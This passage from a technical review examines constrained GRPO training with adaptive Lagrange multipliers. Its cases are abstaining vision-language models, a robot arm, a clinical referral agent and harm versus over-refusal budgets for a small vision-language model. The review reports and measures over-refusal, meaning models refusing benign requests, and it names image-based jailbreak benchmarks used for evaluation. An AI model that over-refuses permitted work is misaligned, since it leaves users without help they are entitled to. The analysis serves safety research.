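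In this experiment the constraint, getting the answer right, was hard to satisfy, and the reward for brevity was easy to earn. A harm budget is an easy constraint to satisfy, because the model can refuse. A program can also check arithmetic exactly, whereas a harm scorer makes mistakes. The results are good evidence that per-objective normalization lets the weights control how much each objective influences training, but weaker evidence about how a model would balance harmful compliance against over-refusal.

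### Competition between budgets

Because the weights come from a softmax, raising one lowers the others. If the reward and three constraints each start with a weight of 0.25, raising one constraint's parameter by 1 increases its weight to about 0.48 and lowers the other three weights to about 0.17. Those three stay equal to one another, but they become weaker relative to the KL penalty, which doesn't change.

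This happened in the driving experiment after about 2,500 steps, when driving off-road had become rare but collisions had increased. The weight on collisions rose sharply and the weight on the drivable area fell. Shifting weight this way is useful if every budget is achievable. If one isn't, its weight keeps rising and the others shrink toward zero. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that a single impossible constraint can halt progress on everything else, and suggest adjusting the limits gradually during training.

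Harmful prompts that a model always fails could cause the same problem. They would raise the harm weight, leaving less weight for helpfulness and for any limit on refusals.

The falling reward weight has one benefit on prompts where all the responses are equally harmful. If four such responses have helpfulness rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, an ordinary multiplier leaves the most helpful one with an advantage of 1.34. With a softmax weight of 0.1 on the reward, its advantage is 0.13, so training reinforces that harmful response much less.

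Later methods have kept the separate normalization but dropped the softmax. *SafeDojo* credits Constrained GRPO as its inspiration and uses an ordinary multiplier that can't go below zero. Han, who applies per-objective normalization to harmful prompts, also uses ordinary multipliers and caps them at 10. Without the softmax, a rising harm multiplier doesn't reduce the weight on the reward or on a separate refusal budget, and it can fall to zero when the penalty is no longer needed.

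## Abstention, robot control and clinical agents

Three systems from 2026 use Lagrange multipliers in GRPO for tasks where a model can be too cautious or too reckless. One model must abstain when its evidence is bad, another must steer a robot arm around obstacles, and a third plays a doctor who must decide when to refer a patient. None of them constrains harmful text, but the abstention task is the most similar to the choice between harmful compliance and over-refusal.

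### Three budgets for a model that must sometimes abstain

In *CARGO-VL*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model, to answer questions using an image and a retrieved piece of text. The two can conflict, as in one example where the image supports the answer 2019 but the text gives 2020.

Each training question comes in four versions, in which the image and text are both right, only the image is right, only the text is right, or neither is right. The model should abstain only when neither source is right. GRPO treats the responses to all four versions as a single rollout and compares it with another rollout for the same question. A separate program labels each response as following the image, the text, both or neither, or as abstaining. It uses simple rules for the clear cases and a 27-billion-parameter model for the rest.

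The reward gives points for correctly deciding whether to answer, for relying on the right source and for getting the answer right. It adds one bonus for consistent behavior across the four versions and another that depends mostly on the worst of the four responses. Three constraints, each with its own multiplier, come on top of this:

| Constraint | Questions it applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
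| Unsafe answers | Neither source is right | At most 35% |
| Excessive abstention | At least one source is right | At most 10% |
| Correct answers | At least one source is right | At most 5 percentage points below the accuracy before reinforcement learning |

After every fourth policy update, the ordinary dual update adjusts the multipliers with a step size of 0.05 and caps them at 10. It uses costs measured on a separate batch of 16 examples. If these cover the four versions evenly, four of them call for abstention, so the measured rate of unsafe answers can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The small step size evens out some of this noise.

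It also keeps the multipliers low. The run has 256 policy updates and therefore 64 dual updates, each of which can raise the multiplier on unsafe answers by at most 0.05 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.0325. If that multiplier starts at zero, it can't exceed 2.08, even if the model never abstains.

Jiang and colleagues warn that group normalization can cancel a safety penalty that is constant across the batch, so they subtract each rollout's own costs before normalizing. CARGO-VL measures each cost relative to its budget, but the budgets still cancel because subtracting the same budget from both rollouts doesn't change which one is better. The budgets affect the policy only through the dual update.

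### Fixed penalties against adaptive ones

To test the multipliers, Jiang and colleagues trained a variant with fixed penalties of 1.5 for an unsafe answer and 0.5 for excessive abstention. They evaluated it on 283 held-out questions from CMC-Bench, each in all four versions, and on 846 items from Modality-Bias, a test of whether a model favors images or text when the two conflict. The figures are averages over three runs. An answer counts as unsupported if it matches neither source.

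| Training | Correct when only the image is right | Unsupported answers on conflict items | Abstention on Modality-Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.1% | 13.7% | not reported |
| Adaptive multipliers without the consistency bonus | 44.9% | 22.4% | not reported |
| Fixed penalties with the consistency bonus | 44.9% | 19.6% | 42.0% |
| Full CARGO-VL | 48.1% | 7.3% | 1.1% |

The fixed penalties led to more unsupported answers on one test and far more abstention on the other. If they had only shifted the balance between answering and abstaining, one of these figures should have improved.

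Still, the comparison wasn't fair to fixed penalties. Jiang and colleagues tried only one pair of weights, which they say they didn't tune, whereas the Safe RLHF experiments covered seven weights. The penalty for an unsafe answer was three times the penalty for excessive abstention, so it isn't surprising that the model abstained too often. The fixed version also dropped the constraint on correct answers. In full CARGO-VL, this constraint can penalize excessive abstention a second time, because a model that abstains on an answerable question fails to give the correct answer.

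A better test would keep all three penalties and fix them at their average values from the adaptive run, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. The multiplier on unsafe answers may even have stayed at zero. Before reinforcement learning, the model already met the benchmark's standard on 92.2% of test questions with no valid evidence. That standard is looser than the one in training, because it accepts an answer that matches neither source, while training counts any answer to these questions as unsafe. But if the unsafe rate in training was below 35% from the start, a multiplier that began at zero would have stayed there, and the ablation would have compared a penalty of 1.5 with no penalty.

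The multipliers also didn't produce the improvement on their own. Without the consistency bonus, the model with adaptive multipliers gave more unsupported answers than plain GRPO, which had no multipliers. Any benefit from the multipliers seems to depend on the rest of the reward.

On the CMC-Bench conflict items, full CARGO-VL abstained 53.2% of the time, against 28.5% for the fixed-penalty version. CMC-Bench counts abstention as success in detecting a conflict, although the model is supposed to answer when one of the sources is right. On Modality-Bias, full CARGO-VL abstained on 1.1% of items, followed only the image on 29.2% and only the text on 32.4%, and followed both or neither on the remaining 37% or so. Modality-Bias records which source a model follows, and the reported results don't include accuracy, so much less abstention doesn't mean that the model gave correct answers instead.

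Full CARGO-VL's abstentions and unsupported answers add up to 60.5% of conflict items, which is also hard to explain. If those items are the three versions in which at least one source is wrong, as in the paper's measure of lost accuracy, then given the reported accuracies the total could be at most about 50%. Either the two rates use a different set of items, or one of the figures is wrong.

### Two rollouts per group

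CARGO-VL samples two rollouts per group and normalizes their summed rewards, so the better rollout gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, unless they tie. This implies that λ can act only by changing which rollout scores higher, though Jiang and colleagues don't report this.

Suppose rollout A handles the three answerable versions perfectly but answers the version with no valid evidence. Rollout B abstains on that version but follows the text when only the image is right. Jiang and colleagues' reward formula gives A 2.53 and B 2.49, so A wins when every multiplier is zero. Penalties are averaged over the four versions, so A's unsafe answer lowers its score by λ/4, where λ is the multiplier on unsafe answers. If the other multipliers stay at zero, B wins once λ passes about 0.17. Raising λ from 0.2 to 2 then makes no difference to this pair.

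Over many questions, the effect is more gradual. A given λ reverses the comparisons in which the unsafe rollout leads by less than λ/4, so λ = 0.5 reverses leads of up to 0.125 and λ = 2 reverses leads of up to 0.5. Many other comparisons don't need the multiplier. If two otherwise perfect rollouts differ only in whether they abstain when there is no valid evidence, the safer one's reward is already about 0.7 higher.

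The fixed penalty of 1.5 reverses leads of up to 0.375. An adaptive multiplier that started at zero would need at least 47 of the 64 dual updates to become that strong, so the adaptive run penalized unsafe answers less than the fixed run did for almost three quarters of training. A heavier penalty on unsafe answers therefore probably doesn't explain the adaptive run's lower rate of unsupported answers.

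GRPO can work well with only two rollouts. In *It Takes Two*, Wu (2025) found that GRPO with two rollouts kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, using 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. Unscaled advantages or per-objective normalization would make the size of the penalty matter again without extra sampling.

### Predicted collisions as a cost

*SafeDojo* uses per-objective normalization, with 16 trajectories per group, to train a robot arm to move objects without touching obstacles. Practicing on a real robot would cause collisions, so the policy trains inside a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each movement. A classifier estimates from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded, and the reward is the average of its estimates. Another network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.

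The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a short collision isn't averaged away in a long trajectory. If the probability is 0.9 for 16 of 240 steps and zero for the rest, the cost is 0.9, while an average over all the steps would be 0.06. The multiplier follows the ordinary dual update with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. The cost is graded, so this budget isn't a collision rate.

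The paper compares SafeDojo with six other methods on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 16 tasks at each of two levels. Level I places obstacles near the target object. Level II places them along the arm's path and tests generalization, because the training uses only Level I. The table includes four of the six:

- **OpenVLA-OFT** is the starting model, trained only to imitate demonstrations.
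- **AEGIS** adds a filter that corrects risky actions while the robot is moving.
- **SafeVLA** trains with a safety constraint but no world model.
- **WMPO** trains in a world model but has no safety cost.

Safe success means completing the task without a collision. The collision rates below are averages of the paper's results for individual tasks.

| Method | Level I success | Level I safe success | Level I collisions | Level II success | Level II safe success | Level II collisions |
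|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 52.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | **18.5%** | 33.1% | 30.5% | **11.5%** |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 24.1% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 55.8% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| SafeDojo | **64.5%** | **53.3%** | 27.3% | **57.0%** | **49.6%** | 26.3% |

SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe success at both levels, mostly because it completed more tasks. Its collision rate was only slightly below SafeVLA's on Level I and slightly above it on Level II. AEGIS collided least and completed the fewest tasks. WMPO is the closest comparison because it also uses a world model and trains a separate policy for each task. SafeDojo collided less often than WMPO at both levels, which suggests that the safety cost helped. The comparison doesn't show whether the multiplier had to be adaptive.

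The evidence on that question comes from a single Level I task, with the multiplier starting at 0.3. The adaptive version completed the task in 60% of attempts and completed it safely in 48%. Without adaptation, the figures were 68% and 46%. The adaptive multiplier therefore roughly halved the share of attempts that succeeded but involved a collision, from 22% to 12%. It increased safe success by only two percentage points, which is one attempt if each figure comes from 50 attempts, as the rounding suggests.

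The multiplier's starting value had a much larger effect on the same task:

| Starting multiplier | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

With enough training, the dual update should bring the multiplier to about the same level wherever it starts. These results suggest that the multiplier adapted too slowly. Even if the predicted cost were zero, each update would lower it by only 0.01, so a run starting at 0.6 would need 40 updates to reach 0.2. The main experiments start it at 0.2 because that value did best in this test, but choosing it this way took the same kind of trial and error that a budget is supposed to replace.

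The results on real robots were stronger. Over five tasks with ten attempts each, SafeDojo succeeded 76% of the time and succeeded safely 70% of the time. SafeVLA's rates were 40% and 36%. WoVR, another world-model method but one without a safety cost, succeeded 66% of the time but safely only 22% of the time.

### A clinical agent with a safety budget of zero

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Beacon, simulates a doctor's office using 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners. One language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The doctor can question and examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer the patient to a specialist. A consultation lasts at most ten turns.

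The reward covers the diagnosis and the treatment, and there are two costs. The safety cost is 1 if the model treats a patient who needed a referral or refers one whom a general practitioner could have treated, and 0 otherwise. Its budget is zero. The other cost is the price of the tests, with a budget of $100 per consultation. Both multipliers follow the ordinary dual update, and the safety multiplier is capped at 6. Chen and colleagues based the method on Constrained GRPO and kept its per-objective normalization, but not its softmax.

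A safety budget of zero removes much of the point of an adaptive multiplier. The measured cost can't be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Unless the model stops making mistakes, the multiplier climbs toward its upper limit of 6 and, given enough updates, stays there as a fixed weight. Chen and colleagues chose that limit by trying several values, so they were tuning the weight by hand. A zero budget also violates Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the budget.

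They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this method and with ordinary GRPO on a summed reward, tuning the weights for both. The test set had 485 patients, 201 of whom needed a referral.

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Needless referrals | Test costs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% | $445 |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% | $435 |

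The constrained version was better than ordinary GRPO on every measure, but its safety advantage was small. It missed about 3 fewer referrals among the 201 patients, a difference well within the sampling error. The two versions differ in both normalization and multipliers, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Test spending barely changed and ended at more than four times the budget. The budget was achievable in this environment, since Kimi K2.6, a much larger model that Chen and colleagues tested without any training, spent $34 per patient, but it also referred 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated.

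The model made almost as many wrong decisions after constrained training as before it. The percentages in the table imply about 240 wrong decisions for the original model, 249 after GRPO and 239 after constrained training. Chen and colleagues report a larger gain, from 47.4% to 51.0% correct decisions, but the original model's error rates imply that it was already right 50.5% of the time. The same calculation reproduces the reported figure for GRPO.

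Part of the problem is that a single cost covers two opposite mistakes. Sending home a patient with cancer counts the same as referring a patient to a specialist unnecessarily, and a model can trade one mistake for the other without changing the average. On this test set, a doctor who never referred anyone would make 201 wrong decisions, fewer than any of the three models, but would miss every patient who needed a specialist. CARGO-VL avoids this by setting separate budgets for unsafe answers and excessive abstention.

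## Harm and refusal budgets for a vision-language model

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han uses GRPO to train a vision-language model under two budgets, one for harmful help and one for over-refusal, each enforced by its own multiplier. Of the existing experiments, this comes closest to running Safe RLHF with GRPO instead of PPO. Apart from the images, the main difference is that Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on human labels, whereas Han computes the cost with general-purpose scorers not trained for the task.

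### Prompts, rewards and budgets

The policy is Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The dataset labels each prompt as harmful or benign. For a harmful prompt, the scorer estimates the probability p_h that the response gives substantive, actionable help. For a benign prompt, it estimates the probability p_r that the response declines or deflects the request and the probability p_f that the response usefully addresses it. The scorer receives the request and the response but not the image. It does not classify the request as harmful or benign, because models like it flag too many benign requests as harmful, and a reward based on those classifications would push the policy toward refusing everything.

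The base reward is

harmful prompts: 1 − p_h
benign prompts: 0.65 p_f + 0.35 (1 − p_r)

Training maximizes this reward while keeping the average p_h on harmful prompts and the average p_r on benign prompts each at or below 0.10. The policy step subtracts λ_h p_h on harmful prompts and λ_r p_r on benign ones. After every step, the dual update adjusts each multiplier, with a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10. The measured rate is a moving average with a smoothing coefficient of 0.3.

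Each prompt has only one of the two costs, so harm and refusal never trade off within a group. On a harmful prompt, the reward and the penalty both favor the less harmful response, and λ_h only sets how strongly. The budgets conflict because the same network handles both harmful and benign prompts, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may start refusing benign ones.

Training lasts 80 steps, with eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt, for a total of 2,560 responses. The harmful prompts come from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of attacks that pair images with text. Han sampled four responses to each of 598 candidate prompts, kept the 130 that produced both harmful and harmless responses, and trained on 120 of those. The other prompts would mostly have produced groups without a safety signal.

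This selection leaves out every prompt on which all four responses were harmful, so the experiment does not test the hardest case for GRPO. It also means that the 10% limit applies to a set of borderline prompts, not to the mix of requests that users send.

The benign training prompts are 200 queries from MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that look risky. For evaluation, Han uses 1,037 adversarial prompts from four benchmarks and 100 other MOSSBench queries. A separate language model, Qwen3.8-Max, labels each response as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one. Before training, the policy gave harmful answers to 17.1% of the adversarial prompts and refused 3% of the benign ones.

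### Good rankings and wrong averages

Han tests two scorers. One is Jev, a proprietary model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text. The other imitates Jev with Qwen3.5-4B, a frozen four-billion-parameter model, using the method from *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026). This method numbers the options, ends the prompt with the beginning of an answer, and reads the probability the model assigns to each number. The open scorer needs no training and runs locally.

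Researchers usually evaluate scorers by how well they rank responses. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on ten kinds of alignment failure and found a median AUROC of 0.886. AUROC is the probability that a scorer scores a random failure higher than a random normal response. On Han's training responses, the open scorer's AUROC for harm was 0.84 to 0.90, almost as high as Jev's.

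AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. But this also halves the average score, which the dual update compares with the budget. This problem was known in reinforcement learning before GRPO. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that a constant error in the estimated reward may not matter, since the same policy still maximizes it, while the same error in the cost can produce a badly wrong multiplier. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) add that even a small error makes the multiplier rise when it should fall if the true cost is just under the limit and the estimate is just over it.

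Han works out where such an error leads. Let h be the true rate of harmful responses, ε the budget and b the scorer's bias, so that the scorer's average is h + b. The multiplier can stop changing in only three ways. If it stops between its limits, the update must be zero, which means h + b = ε. If it is stuck at the cap, the update must still be pushing it up or be zero, so h + b ≥ ε. If it stays at zero, h + b ≤ ε. Subtracting b from both sides gives the true rate:

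| State of the multiplier | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | equal to ε | equal to ε − b |
| Saturated | at least ε | at least ε − b |
| Inactive | at most ε | at most ε − b |

Suppose the harm budget is 10%. A scorer that overstates harm by 4 percentage points steers the model toward a true rate of 6%, and one that understates it by 4 points steers it toward 14%. If the scorer overstates harm by 16 points, the target is −6%, which no model can reach, so the multiplier rises to its cap, and the cap determines the result. If the scorer understates harm by 20 points and the model gives harmful answers 25% of the time, the measured rate is 5%, which is under budget, so the multiplier falls to zero.

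The argument covers only the points where a multiplier can stay constant. It doesn't show that training will reach one of them, and b can change as the policy changes.

*Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for DA-GRPO, a method that trains a small on-device model to decide when to ask a larger model in the cloud for help. Each request counts as 1 toward a budget that limits the share of questions that use the cloud, for example to 30%. The paper proves that if the multiplier settles above zero, the expected share equals the budget. In its experiments, multipliers with different starting values converged to similar levels, and cloud use stayed close to 30%.

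The proof assumes an unbiased estimate of the cost, which is reasonable for DA-GRPO because a program can count cloud requests exactly. Lamb and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that exceed a resource limit, and a program can count those overruns too. No program can count harmful answers exactly, so the assumption fails for a harm budget unless someone corrects the scorer.

### Inflating and deflating the scores

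To test the prediction, Han changed Jev's probabilities without changing their order. Raising a probability to the power 0.3 inflates it, so 0.5 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.50. Cubing deflates it, so 0.5 becomes 0.125 and 0.1 becomes 0.001. Han used the changed scores only in the penalty and the measured rate, and kept the originals in the base reward. All four runs in the table use unscaled advantages and two 10% budgets. The multipliers are averages over the last 15 steps of one seed, and the harm rates are averages over three seeds.

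| Scores in the penalty and measured rate | λ_h | λ_r | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1% |
| Original | 1.42 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Corrected | 1.84 | 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Deflated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.2% |

Each version reached the same state in all three seeds. With deflated scores, λ_h briefly rose to almost 0.6 and then returned to zero, and the model ended up no safer than one trained without a budget.

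With the inflated scores, both multipliers saturated at the cap, but the damage was limited. Harm was slightly lower than with the original scores, although over-refusal was 5% in the one seed with a reported figure, compared with 3%. Changing the budget would have had no effect while the multipliers were at the cap, so the operator lost control over the harm rate. The outcome might have been much worse with a cap of 100.

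The open scorer has a natural bias of this kind. On benign training prompts, its average refusal probability was 0.18, while the true rate according to the labels was 0.02. A scorer can do well across a mixture of questions and still be far off on one of them, especially when the event is rare. Li and Wagle found the same method well calibrated on JevBench, a general test of decision models, where its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.057.

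Because the bias of 0.16 exceeded the budget of 0.10, the refusal multiplier kept rising, as expected. It reached 2.8 by the end of training, even though the model was refusing only 2% of benign requests. At a measured rate of 0.18, the dual update adds 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over 80 steps, which is close to the observed value. At that pace, λ_r would need 250 steps to reach the cap, so it was still heading toward saturation when training stopped.

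The false alarm about refusals also weakened the harm budget. Training penalized refusals even though they hardly ever happened, and this also discouraged the model from refusing harmful prompts, where refusing is the right response. With unscaled advantages, the budget reduced harm only from 13.1% to 11.9%.

### Correcting the scores

To fix this, Han converts the scores into rates. He saves responses from a training run without a budget, has Qwen3.8-Max label them, and fits an isotonic map, a step function that never decreases. If 30% of the responses with scores around 0.6 are harmful, the map turns 0.6 into 0.3. About 200 labels per question reduced the open scorer's bias to around 0.01.

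The responses have to come from the whole run because the bias changes during training. The open scorer understated harm by 0.24 early on, but by only 0.02 on average over the run. Its refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout. A formula in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, suggests why. If a yes-or-no judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, it reports a rate of

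s × h + f × (1 − h)

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a true rate of 50% appears as 45%, and a true rate of 2% appears as 11.4%. The same judge therefore understates the rate of a common event and overstates the rate of a rare one. Harm became less common during training, while refusals of benign requests were rare throughout.

Fiedler also shows that a correction fitted to one model's answers can fail on another's. One judge in his study could barely tell Gemma 3's correct biology answers from its wrong ones but did much better on Qwen 2.5's. In his simulations, sharing a correction between models that differed this much was worse than using no correction. A policy late in training is in some respects a different model from the one that produced the labels. To check whether the correction still held, Han had every training response in one calibrated run labeled. From step 20 on, the corrected estimates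 stayed within 0.03 of the labeled rates.

That check suggests the multiplier may not have settled. The labeled harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%, so the corrected estimate was at most about 6.2%. An interior multiplier stays constant only when the estimate equals the 10% budget. At 6.2% or less, the dual update lowers λ_h by at least 0.019 per step, so the penalty was probably still falling when training ended. The harm rate may be low partly because the multiplier had not yet come down.

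The penalty and the measured rate use the corrected scores, but the base reward uses the raw ones. A step function can give the same corrected score to four harmful responses with raw scores of 0.62, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.71, whereas GRPO can still use the raw scores to distinguish the least harmful one. Using the map in the base reward as well raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0% with Jev. Harm also rose from 7.6% to 8.7% with the open scorer and a smooth map, which has no steps. Lost distinctions between responses therefore can't fully explain the increases, unless the smooth map also shrank the differences that mattered. Each comparison uses one seed.

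Han also tried simpler repairs with the open scorer and unscaled advantages. Dropping the refusal budget removes the false alarm but leaves the harm budget using raw scores. Over three seeds, this gave 9.1% harm, compared with 11.9% for the two uncorrected budgets and 6.1% for the two corrected ones. The corrected refusal multiplier stayed close to zero, so the drop from 9.1% to 6.1% must come mainly from correcting the harm scores. The map changes both how λ_h moves and how the penalty compares responses, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

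### Results for four forms of the advantage

The next table gives held-out harm measured with the open scorer. The figures are averages over three seeds, except in the row for batch-level scaling, which has one. Without a budget, per-objective normalization is the same as standard GRPO.

| Form of the advantage | No budget | Uncorrected budgets | Corrected budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward normalization (standard GRPO) | 8.9% | — | 10.2% |
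| Batch-level scaling | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Unscaled advantages | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Per-objective normalization | 8.9% | 7.6% | **4.8%** |

The best result, 4.8%, is lower than standard GRPO's in every seed. Over the three seeds, the corrected budgets removed 168 harmful responses and added 40. The correction and the way the advantage was normalized both mattered. Per-objective normalization with uncorrected scores improved on standard GRPO by only 1.3 percentage points, and the corrected budgets did not help under summed-reward normalization.

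The improvement was largest for attacks that hide the harmful request in the image. On 441 of these, harm fell from 10.1% under standard GRPO to 5.1%. The scorer never sees the image, but it can help here because responses that comply often name what the image shows. In a Jev run without a budget, 32 of 59 harmful responses to such attacks stated the activity in their first sentences.

Han also tested the models on HADES, a benchmark of optimized attack images not used in training. Harm fell from 28.9% under standard GRPO to 12.8%, which is a large improvement but still above the 10% budget. A budget controls the harm rate on the training prompts, and harder prompts can produce a higher rate.

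Without a budget, unscaled advantages leave harm at 13.1%, a worse starting point, so part of their gain only makes up for the weaker updates that come from dropping the division. Per-objective normalization moved the policy about twice as far from the reference model in KL divergence, so its lead over unscaled advantages may reflect stronger optimization. On harmful prompts, a multiplier of 2 makes the safety update roughly three times as strong as in standard GRPO. Han reports no fixed-weight run with per-objective normalization, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 4.8% required an adaptive multiplier and how much would have come from a larger fixed weight on harmful prompts.

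### Ineffective here, too strong in the gridworld

Under summed-reward normalization, λ_h rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model became no safer. In the gridworld of Girgis and colleagues, the same normalization reduced violations almost to zero with small multipliers. The two results have the same cause, although they appear contradictory.

In the gridworld, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal, so the rewards tied whenever all eight attempts in a group succeeded or all failed. In those groups, the on-off effect made even a tiny penalty act at full strength.

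On Han's harmful prompts, the reward never ties in this way because it is already a safety score. With raw scores, the penalized reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p_h. The penalty contributes a weight of λ/(1 + λ) against harm and the reward contributes 1/(1 + λ), which sum to 1 for every λ, including λ = 0. Standard GRPO therefore already gives harm its full negative weight, and the penalty doesn't increase it.

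The table compares the total push against the cost in the two cases, using ordinary multipliers in place of the gridworld's softmax weights.

| λ | Tied rewards, summed | Safety reward, summed | Tied rewards, per-objective | Safety reward, per-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Under summed-reward normalization, the push has the same size for every positive multiplier. It looked too strong in the gridworld because the multipliers were small, and too weak in Han's experiment because the multiplier was large and rising. A developer can predict which problem will appear by checking whether the reward often ties within a group, in which case a small penalty will dominate, or already measures safety, in which case a large penalty will do nothing.

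With corrected scores, the cancellation isn't exact. As λ_h grows, the comparison between responses depends more on the mapped value, whose steps can hide differences between them. This might explain why harm was slightly higher with the budgets (10.2%) than without them (8.9%), although the gap could also be due to chance.

### Tighter budgets and fixed weights

To see whether the budget works as a control, Han trained with harm budgets of 20%, 10% and 5%, using Jev's original scores and unscaled advantages. He also trained with two fixed multipliers. Each row is a single run, and the last two columns are averages over its final 15 steps.

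| Training | Held-out harm | Over-refusal | Measured harm in training | λ_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 12.2% | 4% | 0.23 | 0 |
| 20% budget | 12.0% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 10% budget | 7.6% | 3% | 0.12 | 1.42 |
| 5% budget | 6.5% | 3% | 0.09 | 3.78 |
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 8.1% | 5% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1.42 | 12.0% | 4% | — | 1.42 |

Tighter budgets gave lower harm on all four benchmarks. Under the 20% budget, λ_h rose to 0.98, then fell back to zero by step 53 and stayed there, whereas a fixed penalty would have kept the same weight throughout training.

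The run did not meet its 5% harm budget at any point in 80 steps. At the end, the measured harm rate was still 9% and the multiplier was still rising. Han reports that the multiplier settled in a run of 120 steps. In the shorter run, the budget made the model safer by continuing to penalize harm, but held-out harm was 6.5%, so an operator who read "5%" as a guarantee would have been misled.

The results with fixed multipliers are harder to interpret. Han found that fixing the multiplier at 2, its peak in the 10% run, matched the budget's result, while fixing it at 1.42, its value at the end of that run, did no better than training without a budget. He takes this to mean that the right weight can be found only from the multiplier's path. However, going from 1.42 to 2 strengthens the update on harmful prompts by only about a quarter, from 2.42 to 3 times its original size. It would be surprising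 if that alone cut harm by 3.9 percentage points.

Differences between seeds are large enough to account for it. Han repeated the 10% budget with three seeds:

| Seed | No budget | 10% budget | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.2% | 7.6% | 4.6 points |
| Second | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.7 points |
| Third | 10.0% | 9.8% | 0.2 points |

The same budget led to harm rates from 5.1% to 9.8% across seeds, a wider range than the gap between the harm rates for the two fixed multipliers. With the third seed, the budget had almost no effect. Han attributes this to the early measurements. That run's harm estimate started at 0.20, compared with 0.26 and 0.36 in the others, so its multiplier rose less. In theory, the starting estimate shouldn't matter once the multiplier settles, so its influence here is another sign that 80 steps are too few.

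Corrected scores gave steadier but not identical results. With Jev, they lowered average harm from 7.5% to 5.8%. Harm fell in two seeds and did not change in the third.

### Over-refusal

Han's summary reports over-refusal at or below 2% on 400 benign queries. On the 100 held-out MOSSBench queries, which are meant to provoke over-refusal, the best method refused 4.0% on average, compared with 1.3% for standard GRPO. The 400 queries appear to combine these 100 with 300 safe situations from another benchmark, MSSBench, where the models refused less than 1%, so the increase looks smaller in the combined rate.

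In absolute terms the increase is small, about 12 refusals instead of 4 over three seeds. The untrained model's refusal rate was 3%, and all these rates are well below the 10% budget. But the safer model did refuse more often, which the pooled figure doesn't show.

Over-refusal never came near its limit, so the corrected refusal multiplier stayed at or close to zero. The experiments therefore test the harm budget thoroughly but barely test the refusal budget. They show that a biased scorer can trigger a refusal budget by mistake, but they don't show what happens when both budgets bind and conflict.

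When Han instructed the untrained model to decline harmful requests, harm fell to 5.0%, nearly as low as in the best trained model, but the model refused 25% of the held-out MOSSBench queries. Training that started from this prompt would have had to reduce refusals without increasing harm, which is the situation two budgets are supposed to handle.

The method's effect may also depend on how safe the model already is. For an eight-billion-parameter model that met the harm budget from the start, the corrected multipliers stayed at zero. The uncorrected budgets raised that model's harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

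### The judge behind the harm rates

Qwen3.8-Max selected the training prompts, supplied the labels for the map and scored the final responses, so the model could partly be learning to satisfy one judge. Han tested this in several ways. A map fitted to labels from Llama-3.3-70B gave 6.6% harm with unscaled advantages, close to the original 6.1%. One human annotator also labeled 200 responses without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed closely with Qwen3.8-Max (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

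A second judge with access to the images was stricter. The table shows results from one seed, using the open scorer and unscaled advantages. The human figures are projected from the 200 labels.

| Judge | No budget | Uncorrected budgets | Corrected budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, text only | 13.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Image-reading judge | 23.2% | 20.8% | 12.6% |
| Human annotator, projected | — | 13.6% | 8.2% |

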